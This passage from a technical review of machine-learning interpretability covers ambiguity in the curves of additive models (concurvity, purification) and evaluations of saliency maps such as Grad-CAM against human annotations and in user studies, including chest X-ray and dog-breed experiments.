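Someone reading the third pair would think that x₂ lowers the outcome. The three models' predictions differ only when the features have different values, which never happens in the training data, so accuracy can't be used to tell which pair is right. This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which a sum of other features' curves can reproduce one feature's curve. The theorem about unstable rankings depends on the same ambiguity, but here it affects a curve's whole shape.

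Concurvity can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feature Z that follows a bell curve around zero and a second feature equal to |Z|. Their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve for Z reproduces |Z| exactly.

Concurvity can also arise from having too little data. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the population, which more data can't remove, from concurvity in the sample, which more data may remove. For example, if a lender has only 50 past applicants, each with a different income, a sufficiently jagged income curve can match the age curve's value for every applicant, even if income and age are unrelated. Ruling this out takes more data when the curves are more flexible, which makes it a particular concern for neural networks.

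### A penalty for correlated curves

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training error to discourage such solutions. With p features, the penalty is proportional to

R = (2/(p(p − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ |Corr(fᵢ(Xᵢ), fⱼ(Xⱼ))|

The penalty is the average strength of the correlation between two features' contributions, taken over all pairs of features. In the example above, the contributions 5x and −3x have a correlation of −1, so they get the maximum penalty. The pairs (2x, 0) and (0, 2x) get no penalty, because a flat curve doesn't vary with anything. The penalty therefore removes contributions that cancel out, but it doesn't distinguish between the two remaining pairs.

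They found the same thing in experiments where the outcome equaled the first of two features, training models from 40 random starting points in each setting. Models with the penalty relied on one feature or the other arbitrarily when the two were identical, but usually relied on the first when the correlation was 0.9.

The penalty was also useful on real data. Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models on California house prices from 60 random starting points, with and without it. The penalty raised the average test error from about 0.58 to 0.64, but it also shrank the contributions of population and number of households, which had largely cancelled out without it. The curve for median income barely changed. The importance of most features also varied less between training runs. For longitude and latitude, however, the importances split into two groups, because different runs favoured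 different features. A user who trained only one model could not tell this from its plot.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that the penalty measures only linear correlation. In their tests, a stronger penalty made the contributions less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly.

They also show that accuracy can be a poor guide to which features matter. In their artificial data, the outcome depends directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is almost exactly the square of another feature, X₃. Neural additive models that used the three correct features had an average error of 0.528 over five runs. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error to 0.539, but this difference was no larger than the spread between runs. The researchers recommend letting experts choose from several good models, since the experts may know which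 features could plausibly cause the outcome.

### Effects that depend on a combination

The second kind of failure occurs even when the features are independent and the data are unlimited. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product, much like the earlier problem of detecting an edge between two pixels. The outcome averages 0 whichever value x₁ takes, and the same is true of x₂. The best additive model therefore has two flat curves and always predicts 0, even though the features completely determine the outcome.

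An irrelevant feature would also have a flat curve, so the plot can't distinguish the two cases. The model's poor accuracy is a clue. An unrestricted model would make no errors here, while the additive model's mean squared error is 1, equal to the variance of the outcome.

Partial interactions are harder to notice. If the outcome is x₁ + x₁x₂, the best curve for x₁ rises by 2 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1. The true effect of that change is 4 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is −1, so the curve shows the correct average effect but is wrong in every individual case. The pneumonia model had an interaction of this kind between age and cancer. Risk rose with age for patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest, so a single curve for age would have misdescribed one of the groups. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the pattern among cancer patients reflects the difference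 between childhood and adult cancers.

### Where to put a shared effect

Pairwise terms can represent such interactions, but they introduce another ambiguity. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and the outcome is again their product, so it is 1 only when both are 1. One way to write the model is as a single pairwise term, x₁x₂, with no curves for the individual features. Another is

x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

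In the second model, each feature has its own upward-sloping curve. The two models always make the same predictions, but in the first, neither feature appears to have an effect of its own.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, resolve this with a convention, the functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a constant, single-feature terms, pairwise terms and so on. Each term contains only what the simpler ones can't express, so every row and column in a table of pairwise effects must average zero. Their procedure, purification, moves any non-zero average out of the table and into the curve for the corresponding feature.

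For the product, the table starts with these values:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the rows average 0 and 1/2. Purification subtracts these averages from the rows and adds them to the curve for x₁. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, and these go to the curve for x₂. The last step moves the average of each curve into the constant. This gives the second formula above:

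| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The predictions stay the same throughout. With less regular data, moving the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the procedure repeats until all of them are zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly. The procedure works on tables, so a neural network's pairwise term would first have to be approximated by a grid.

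In the unpurified map of latitude and longitude for California house prices, the most expensive property appeared to be in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact by moving the general effects of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the single-feature curves. On data about reoffending, many single-feature effects from one boosted-tree model had the opposite sign to those from other additive models. Purified effects agreed much better across models.

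The result still depends on how common each combination is. If x₂ is 1 for 90% of people and independent of x₁, the purified curve for x₁ rises by 0.9 instead of 0.5, because x₁ makes a difference for more people. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of distribution changed the strength of the effects in the reoffending model, but not their signs. In a model of deaths in intensive care, it changed the shape of the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. They argue for using the true distribution of the data, which users have to estimate. Purification also can't help when two features are always equal, because the pairs of curves (2x, 0) and (0, 2x) contain no interaction to move.

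### Equal accuracy, different stories

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting an additive model on ten datasets, but did not include neural additive models. Four of the best methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, yet the curves often disagreed. On the reoffending data, splines (AUC 0.743) showed a strong effect of race, while a version of the explainable boosting machine that concentrates on the most useful features (AUC 0.745) showed almost none.

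The flat curve for race doesn't mean that the predictions are unrelated to race, because other features can contain the same information. The advice to train with race included and then delete its curve is therefore less reliable. Deleting the curve removes little of race's effect if the fitting method has already spread that effect across other curves.

Models that concentrated on fewer features also tended to do worse for small groups. On income data, the concentrated version of the explainable boosting machine had an error 5% higher than the ordinary version overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The results for reoffending are less reliable because some groups had only 11 or 31 people.

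Chang and colleagues tested which curves were right by keeping the real features but generating new outcomes from additive models whose curves they knew. Each method tended to do best on outcomes generated by its own kind of model. Splines recovered smooth curves well but jagged ones badly. They were also the most likely to predict accurately while getting the curves wrong, so accuracy is a poor basis for choosing which model's curves to trust.

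The same test weakens the evidence for the dips in risk mentioned earlier, which Chang and colleagues' tree-based models showed at certain blood pressures in the intensive-care data. The dips may reflect more aggressive treatment, since doctors do use such thresholds. But tree-based models also showed a drop near 175 and a jump at 225 when the true curve was smooth, so the dips alone don't establish that explanation.

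Another curve dropped sharply for a clearer reason. Risk fell at 332 on a measure of how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen. Doctors usually don't measure this in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Tree-based models showed the drop clearly, but splines smoothed it over and distorted the curve between 300 and 600.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) is more optimistic, because four methods of fitting additive models, including trees and neural networks, produced closely matching curves on its benchmark. It concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. That seems too strong as a general rule, since fully trained methods can also disagree when they can't represent the same curves, as is often the case with splines and trees. The paper also acknowledges that strongly correlated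 features can leave the curves undetermined.

### Retraining and uncertainty bands

Retraining the same kind of model from different starting points can reveal some of this ambiguity. Suppose half of the trained models use the curves (2x, 0) for two features and the other half use (0, 2x). When both features are 3, each feature contributes 6 in half of the models and 0 in the rest, so its average contribution is 3 with a standard deviation of 3, but every model predicts 6. Wide bands around the curves and a narrow band around the prediction are therefore a sign of concurvity.

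A method that treats the curves as independent can miss this. In the example, it would combine the two standard deviations into one of about 4.2 for a prediction that never varies. The software package *neuralGAM* (2025) avoids this by switching off random units in all the feature networks at once, repeating the prediction many times and measuring how much the total varies. In *Structural Neural Additive Models*, Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023) replace the networks with splines that have only a few hundred parameters in total. This makes it practical to estimate how errors in all the parameters vary together, which is infeasible for ordinary networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

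*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) combines two sources of uncertainty. For each trained model, it estimates how much the last layer's weights could vary while the earlier layers stay fixed. It then adds the variation between separately trained models, which captures some of the uncertainty that the first estimate leaves out.

Another approach is to remove the variation. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, fix the hidden units in advance and train only the final weights. The training problem then has no false optima, so the starting point doesn't matter. But the result can still be wrong. With two identical features, their penalty on large weights would split the effect evenly every time, even if only one influences the outcome, and retraining would no longer reveal the ambiguity.

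Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, instead approximate the whole set of models whose training error, including penalties for complexity, is below a chosen limit. They use curves made of flat steps, which makes the set easier to describe. For each feature, they compute its lowest and highest importance across the set. A feature with a high minimum matters in every model in the set. If two features are identical, each could have a minimum of zero, because a model can use the other alone. Users can also check whether a jump in a curve appears throughout the set, or whether a model with a steadily rising curve would be nearly as good.

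None of these ranges would have shown that the asthma effect was misleading, because more data from the same hospitals would only have narrowed the range around it. They also wouldn't show that the model is missing the product of x₁ and x₂, because with enough data both flat curves would have very narrow bands.

### Reading dozens of curves

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues printed only half in their paper. For models with fewer than 100 terms, they prefer to show all the plots in a scrollable list, with the number of patients at each value. An expert could work through such a list in an afternoon, though checking how the curves depend on each other would take longer.

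Examining every term isn't realistic for their second model, which has 4,456 terms and predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Instead, they sorted the terms by how much each raised a particular patient's risk and showed the top six. They report that fewer than 100 terms are usually relevant to one patient.

These lists are much easier to read, but they can look more precise than they are. For one high-risk patient, the four largest contributions to the log-odds were 0.31 from the number of hospital stays ever, 0.30 from the number in the last 12 months, 0.28 from the last 6 months and 0.21 from the last 3 months. Every stay in the last 3 months also counts towards the other three totals, so the division between the four may be fairly arbitrary. It is safer to read them as one contribution of 1.1 from frequent hospital stays, which roughly triples the odds of returning.

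A short list is also a poor way to find other misleading terms like the one for asthma. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, so it would not appear among the six terms that raised a patient's risk most. Sorting in the other direction might reveal it, but only to someone who looked at a patient with asthma and knew that asthma should not lower the risk.

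## Comparisons with human annotations, and studies of users

The asthma term in the pneumonia model looked wrong only to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Researchers often use human knowledge to judge heatmaps too, comparing each one with the region a person has drawn around an object or a tumour. Other studies give people explanations and measure how they use them.

### The pointing game

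In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside a region that people have marked for the class. The accuracy is the share of maps that score a hit. Petsiuk and colleagues used this test on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO:

| Network and photographs | c-MWP | Class activation mapping | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 80.0% | – | 87.3% |
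| VGG16, COCO | 49.6% | – | 50.7% |
| ResNet50, VOC | 89.2% | 90.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50, COCO | 57.4% | 58.4% | 55.6% |

The c-MWP method passes a class score back through the network as a set of probabilities. Class activation mapping needs a network that ends in pooling, so it has no results for VGG16. RISE had a clear lead in only one row, but it was the only one of the three methods that did not use the network's internals. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM, but on ResNet50 Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as class activation mapping, so its results there should match that column.

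Accuracy was much lower on COCO, probably because its photographs tend to contain more objects, many of them small. A large object near the centre is easy to hit by chance. The test also uses only the brightest point, so a map can score a hit even if most of its brightness lies outside the object.

Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules to include mistaken predictions. They made a map for each of the network's top five predicted classes and let a method reject a class if the map's highest value fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and c-MWP 60.3%. But the threshold applies to values from before the map is rescaled, and the usual heatmap doesn't show those values.

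### Boxes on ImageNet

The ImageNet localisation challenge requires a method to name an object and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. Counting only the network's first guess, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG16, 61.1% for plain gradients on the same network, and 57.2% for class activation mapping on a retrained version of VGG16.

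A wrong class counts as an error even if the box is accurate. VGG16 misclassified 30.4% of the photographs, and Grad-CAM's boxes failed for about 38% of those it classified correctly. The version retrained for class activation mapping misclassified 33.4%, and its boxes failed for about 36% of the rest. Grad-CAM's small lead therefore came from using the original, more accurate classifier rather than from drawing better boxes. With five guesses allowed, class activation mapping had a slightly lower error rate, 45.1% against Grad-CAM's 46.4%.

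### If the model looks at the grass

Petsiuk and colleagues included the pointing game for completeness but argued against relying on it. A model might recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. Suppose such a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cow", which drops to 0.8 when someone covers the cow and to 0.2 when they cover the grass. A faithful map would be brightest on the grass. The pointing game would count that as a miss, yet it would give a hit to a program that ignored the model and outlined the nearest animal.

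Agreement with people therefore measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there are other reasons to think the model relies on the object, a condition Petsiuk and colleagues set for the test.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's maps for a question-answering model with maps of where people had looked to find the answer, using 1,374 pairs of an image and a question. The average rank correlation was 0.136, compared with zero for random maps. The model may have used some of the same regions as people, but a higher correlation would not mean the maps were more faithful.

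Maps that agree equally well with people can also differ in faithfulness. In the malignant breast scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, the class-specific maps from every method highlighted the lesion, but some of these methods did much better than others in deletion tests on the same model.

### One fixed mask for every patient

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays. One set had outlines of each pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia.

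They treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lay in the marked region, then computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights.

They also used the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation images as a control that was the same for every patient. As an upper reference, they trained separate networks to find the regions directly.

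| What marked the region | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the region | 0.404 | 0.596 |

On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM was not significantly different from the fixed mask, and Integrated Gradients was significantly worse. On pneumonia, the fixed mask beat every method except XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients attributions over segments of the image. The fixed mask does well because these conditions tend to appear in similar places. If a study reports overlap without such a control, a map that only highlights the lungs can look informative.

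XRAI agreed best with the marked regions on both datasets, but it failed the random-weights test on both. A method passed if randomising the classifier's weights changed its maps more than they usually differ between two unrelated X-rays. XRAI's maps did not change that much, so part of its agreement with the annotations probably came from the structure of the X-ray rather than from what the classifier had learned. Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed in the tests on everyday photographs, which is another sign that the test's result depends on the task and the threshold.

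Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and compared the two sets of maps by structural similarity. On pneumothorax, the values ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two networks trained to outline the condition reached 0.976. A low value doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed, because two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different evidence. It would still be a problem for a hospital that updates its model and finds that the maps now highlight different regions. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically to locate a disease if that is the purpose, since people have to mark regions to test the maps anyway.

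### Radiologists at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a larger study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US, then tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

Radiologists had marked the most representative point of each of 520 findings in the Stanford X-rays, and 88.8% of these points fell inside the reference outlines. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside them for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer.

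The results varied widely by finding. With the convolutional network, Grad-CAM hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts in the NIH X-rays but only 5.3% of pleural thickenings (thickening of the lining around the lungs) in the Hanoi X-rays. An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so a high hit rate for it is weak evidence of the map's quality.

### Who is at fault when a map misses

A map can miss a finding because the method is poor or because the model never detected the finding. Chapagai and colleagues provide some evidence of the second cause. At Stanford, Grad-CAM hit 54.1% of all annotated findings with the convolutional network, but 68.7% of those the network had reported. A faithful map can't be expected to point to a small nodule that the network overlooked. Part of the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists therefore reflects findings that the network missed.

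The transformer showed the opposite pattern, with 36.8% for all annotated findings and 15.1% for those it had reported. Here the method is a more likely cause. The share of attribution that Grad-CAM placed on the chest correlated only weakly with the shares from LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), although those two correlated fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

The annotation may also be wrong or incomplete. According to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes published with the NIH X-rays after seeing a keyword that software had extracted from the report. The radiologist therefore expected a finding, and a second radiologist without the keyword might have drawn the box elsewhere or not at all.

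Some papers draw strong conclusions even from a small overlap between heatmaps and human annotations. A common measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports an average of 0.08 between Grad-CAM's maps and the lesions that experts had marked. Two regions of equal size with that score would share about 15% of their area. The paper nevertheless calls the localisation "clinically relevant" and describes selected heatmaps as "compelling evidence" that the model had learned real signs of disease. An overlap of 0.08 can't support that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on something irrelevant either.

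Innani and colleagues distinguish causal validity, which is whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, from causability, which is whether the explanation makes sense to an expert. An overlap score is relevant only to causability.

### Plausible maps as a warning system

Nobody has marked the lesion on a new patient's X-ray, so a map's overlap with it can't be measured. Chapagai and colleagues tested a substitute that needs no annotation. They divided the share of a map's attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If the chest covers half the image and gets 80% of the attribution, the value is 1.6. A value of 1 means the chest gets the same share of attribution as it would in a uniform map.

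The hope was that wrong predictions would have lower values. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms, depending on the model and the site, so a warning would have been useful. For each measure, the researchers estimated the chance that a randomly chosen correct report would score higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, where 0.5 means the measure is useless:

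| Site (convolutional network) | Concentration on the chest | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence here means how far the model's output lay from its threshold for reporting a finding. It was a better guide to false alarms than the maps at every site. In Hanoi, discarding the half of the reports with the lowest confidence cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while discarding the half with the least concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%. At NIH, discarding reports by their maps slightly raised the share.

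Combining the two did not help. When Chapagai and colleagues fitted a combination at NIH, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors, so the formula treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, and adding the maps made the detector worse. Across both models and all sites, the data ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011.

The measure is crude because it counts a map on the wrong lung as concentrated on the chest. A radiologist might notice that mistake, but the study did not test this. Both models' Grad-CAM maps did pass the random-weights test, so they weren't arbitrary. Chapagai and colleagues also point out that when a network ends in pooling and a linear layer, the map is the class score split by location, so a strong response in the map does not independently confirm the score.

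### Doctors' ratings and a reader study

Doctors' ratings of maps vary widely between studies. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of Grad-CAM's maps of chest X-rays at an average of 4.39 out of 5.

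The two cases differ in their models, their scans and how the images were selected. The clinicians in the second case saw only images that the model had classified correctly. Their rating therefore can't show whether maps for wrong predictions would have looked worse, as they would need to for a doctor to catch errors. The clinicians also noticed artifacts in 9% of the maps, so a correct prediction did not guarantee a sensible map.

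People can rate a method highly even when it has serious faults. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly, perhaps because its maps are crisp.

Measuring whether doctors make better diagnoses is more informative. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The Grad-CAM maps also agreed well with the lesions that radiologists had marked, with an intersection over union of 0.72 and a pointing-game accuracy of 91%.

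The improvement is hard to interpret because the radiologists had already seen every image once, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time even without heatmaps. A better design would show heatmaps in the first reading for half the images and in the second reading for the other half, with several weeks between readings. It would also need a condition in which the radiologists saw the model's prediction but no map. Arun and colleagues cite an earlier study that made this comparison and found that maps did not improve clinicians' interpretations beyond the prediction alone.

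Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Such results may be one reason not to require explanations. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended.

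### What online workers saw in Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two early studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The first tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. The researchers chose photographs with two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 workers which object the map depicted. The study used 90 combinations of photograph and class, and each map received nine answers.

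Workers named the right object 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. Combining Grad-CAM with deconvolution, a method related to guided backpropagation, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 61.2%. These gains fit how the methods work, since only Grad-CAM separates the two classes. But guessing between two objects would give 50% accuracy, so even the best maps often left workers unsure. The workers never saw a Grad-CAM heatmap on its own.

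The second study compared two networks, VGG16 and the less accurate AlexNet. Fifty-four workers saw a map from each and rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, how much more reliable one network seemed than the other. Both networks had classified every photograph correctly, so the workers could judge them only by their maps. They favoured VGG16 by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

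Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps can help users place trust in the better model. The workers did pick the right network, but they showed most of that preference with guided backpropagation alone, which can produce nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. VGG16's maps may look cleaner because of its architecture. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show whether the workers recognised better evidence or preferred a neater picture. Repeating it with a worse network that produces neater maps would help separate these explanations.

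### Doctors, nurses and hairstyles

Selvaraju and colleagues tested a more practical use of Grad-CAM, finding out why a model fails, on the doctor and nurse classifier described earlier. They built its training set from the top 250 results of an image search for each profession. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but worse on a separate test set, where it labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to check the training images. They found a gender imbalance, and accuracy improved after they corrected it.

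The maps worked well here partly because the shortcut was visible and confined to a small area, and because the researchers could look at many images and knew that accuracy had dropped. A list of the misclassified people might have revealed the same pattern without any maps. In controlled tests with planted shortcuts, attribution methods did much worse when the user didn't know what to look for.

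Still, the researchers needed the maps only to form a hypothesis, which they then confirmed by counting the images and retraining the model. A misleading map would have wasted some of their time. Someone who uses a map to decide whether to accept a single prediction can't check it in this way.

### Trust in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, presents a set of tasks for measuring whether visual explanations help people make decisions with an AI model. Its studies tested four methods, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased people's trust even when the model's prediction was wrong, and they were not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

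Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that when VGG16 made mistakes, the maps for the wrong classes often made those mistakes seem reasonable, which may explain this result. A developer can learn from such maps which objects the network confuses. But someone deciding whether to accept a prediction may be more inclined to believe it after seeing a highlighted region that looks a bit like the wrong answer.

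*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which opinions differ greatly. It also objects to how *HIVE* presents prototype methods, which classify an image by comparing its parts with examples. The first objection applies to ratings of how similar or convincing something is, but less to the finding that people could not tell right predictions from wrong ones, because that task has a correct answer. The second objection doesn't concern Grad-CAM.

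Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured how well people and a model performed together. On ImageNet photographs, attribution maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, teams of a person who saw the maps and the model did worse than the model alone.

Suppose, for example, that a model is right about 80 of 100 dogs, and a user with maps overrules it 15 times. If 5 of those changes correct a mistake and 10 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the user and model together get 75 right. A user who knows less about dogs than the model is likely to lower the total each time they overrule it, unless the map helps them tell good predictions from bad.

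Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic measures of map quality correlated poorly with how well the teams performed. A method could do well in an automatic test and still be no use to the people it was meant for. A map that did badly in such a test could also be helpful, since it might help people recognise a dog by drawing attention to its ears even if the model relied on its fur.

### Predicting the model and predicting the truth

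Because of that last possibility, some studies ask people to predict the model's answer instead of the right one. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) calls this simulatability and counts a success whenever the participant's choice matches the model's, even if both are wrong. Someone who identifies a bird correctly but fails to predict the model's mistake has not understood the model.

The same map can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model mistakes a crow for a raven and the map highlights the bird's beak. A participant who answers "raven" has predicted the model's output correctly but would also have accepted its error. That is a success for a developer looking for flaws but a failure for a birdwatcher relying on the model.

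*Keeping Parts Honest* also asked participants how sure they were, on a four-point scale. With its own method, which explains an image by its parts, average confidence was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. Lower confidence when people are wrong is useful because it gives them a reason to look again, which the trust observed in *HIVE* did not.

Most studies also can't determine how faithful the maps were, so a poor result may be due to the maps or to the people reading them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating the AI. Participants see a line plot with a heatmap over it and predict which of two classes the AI will choose. The heatmap covers 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part of the plot that determines the answer, depending on the group. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the groups must come from the correctness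 of the heatmap or from chance.

### Reading curves

None of these experiments involved the curves of an additive model, and their results only partly apply to them. In principle, a reader can easily predict an additive model's output by looking up each contribution and adding them together. But the pneumonia model has 56 terms, so a test of whether people can predict its output would mostly measure whether they had the patience to look up and add them all.

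Finding a misleading curve is harder and matters more. Researchers could test whether doctors can do this much as they test heatmaps, by giving them an additive model with a few curves known to be wrong. Some errors should contradict what the doctors know, and others should look medically sensible. The number of errors the doctors found would show whether the plots help, and their confidence in the curves they didn't flag would show whether the plots reassure them too much.

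Errors that look sensible would probably be harder to catch. An expert who can think of a reason for a dip in a curve, such as the dips at certain blood pressures in the intensive-care data, may be less likely to check whether it is real. Similarly, a highlighted patch that resembles the wrong animal can make a wrong prediction easier to accept.
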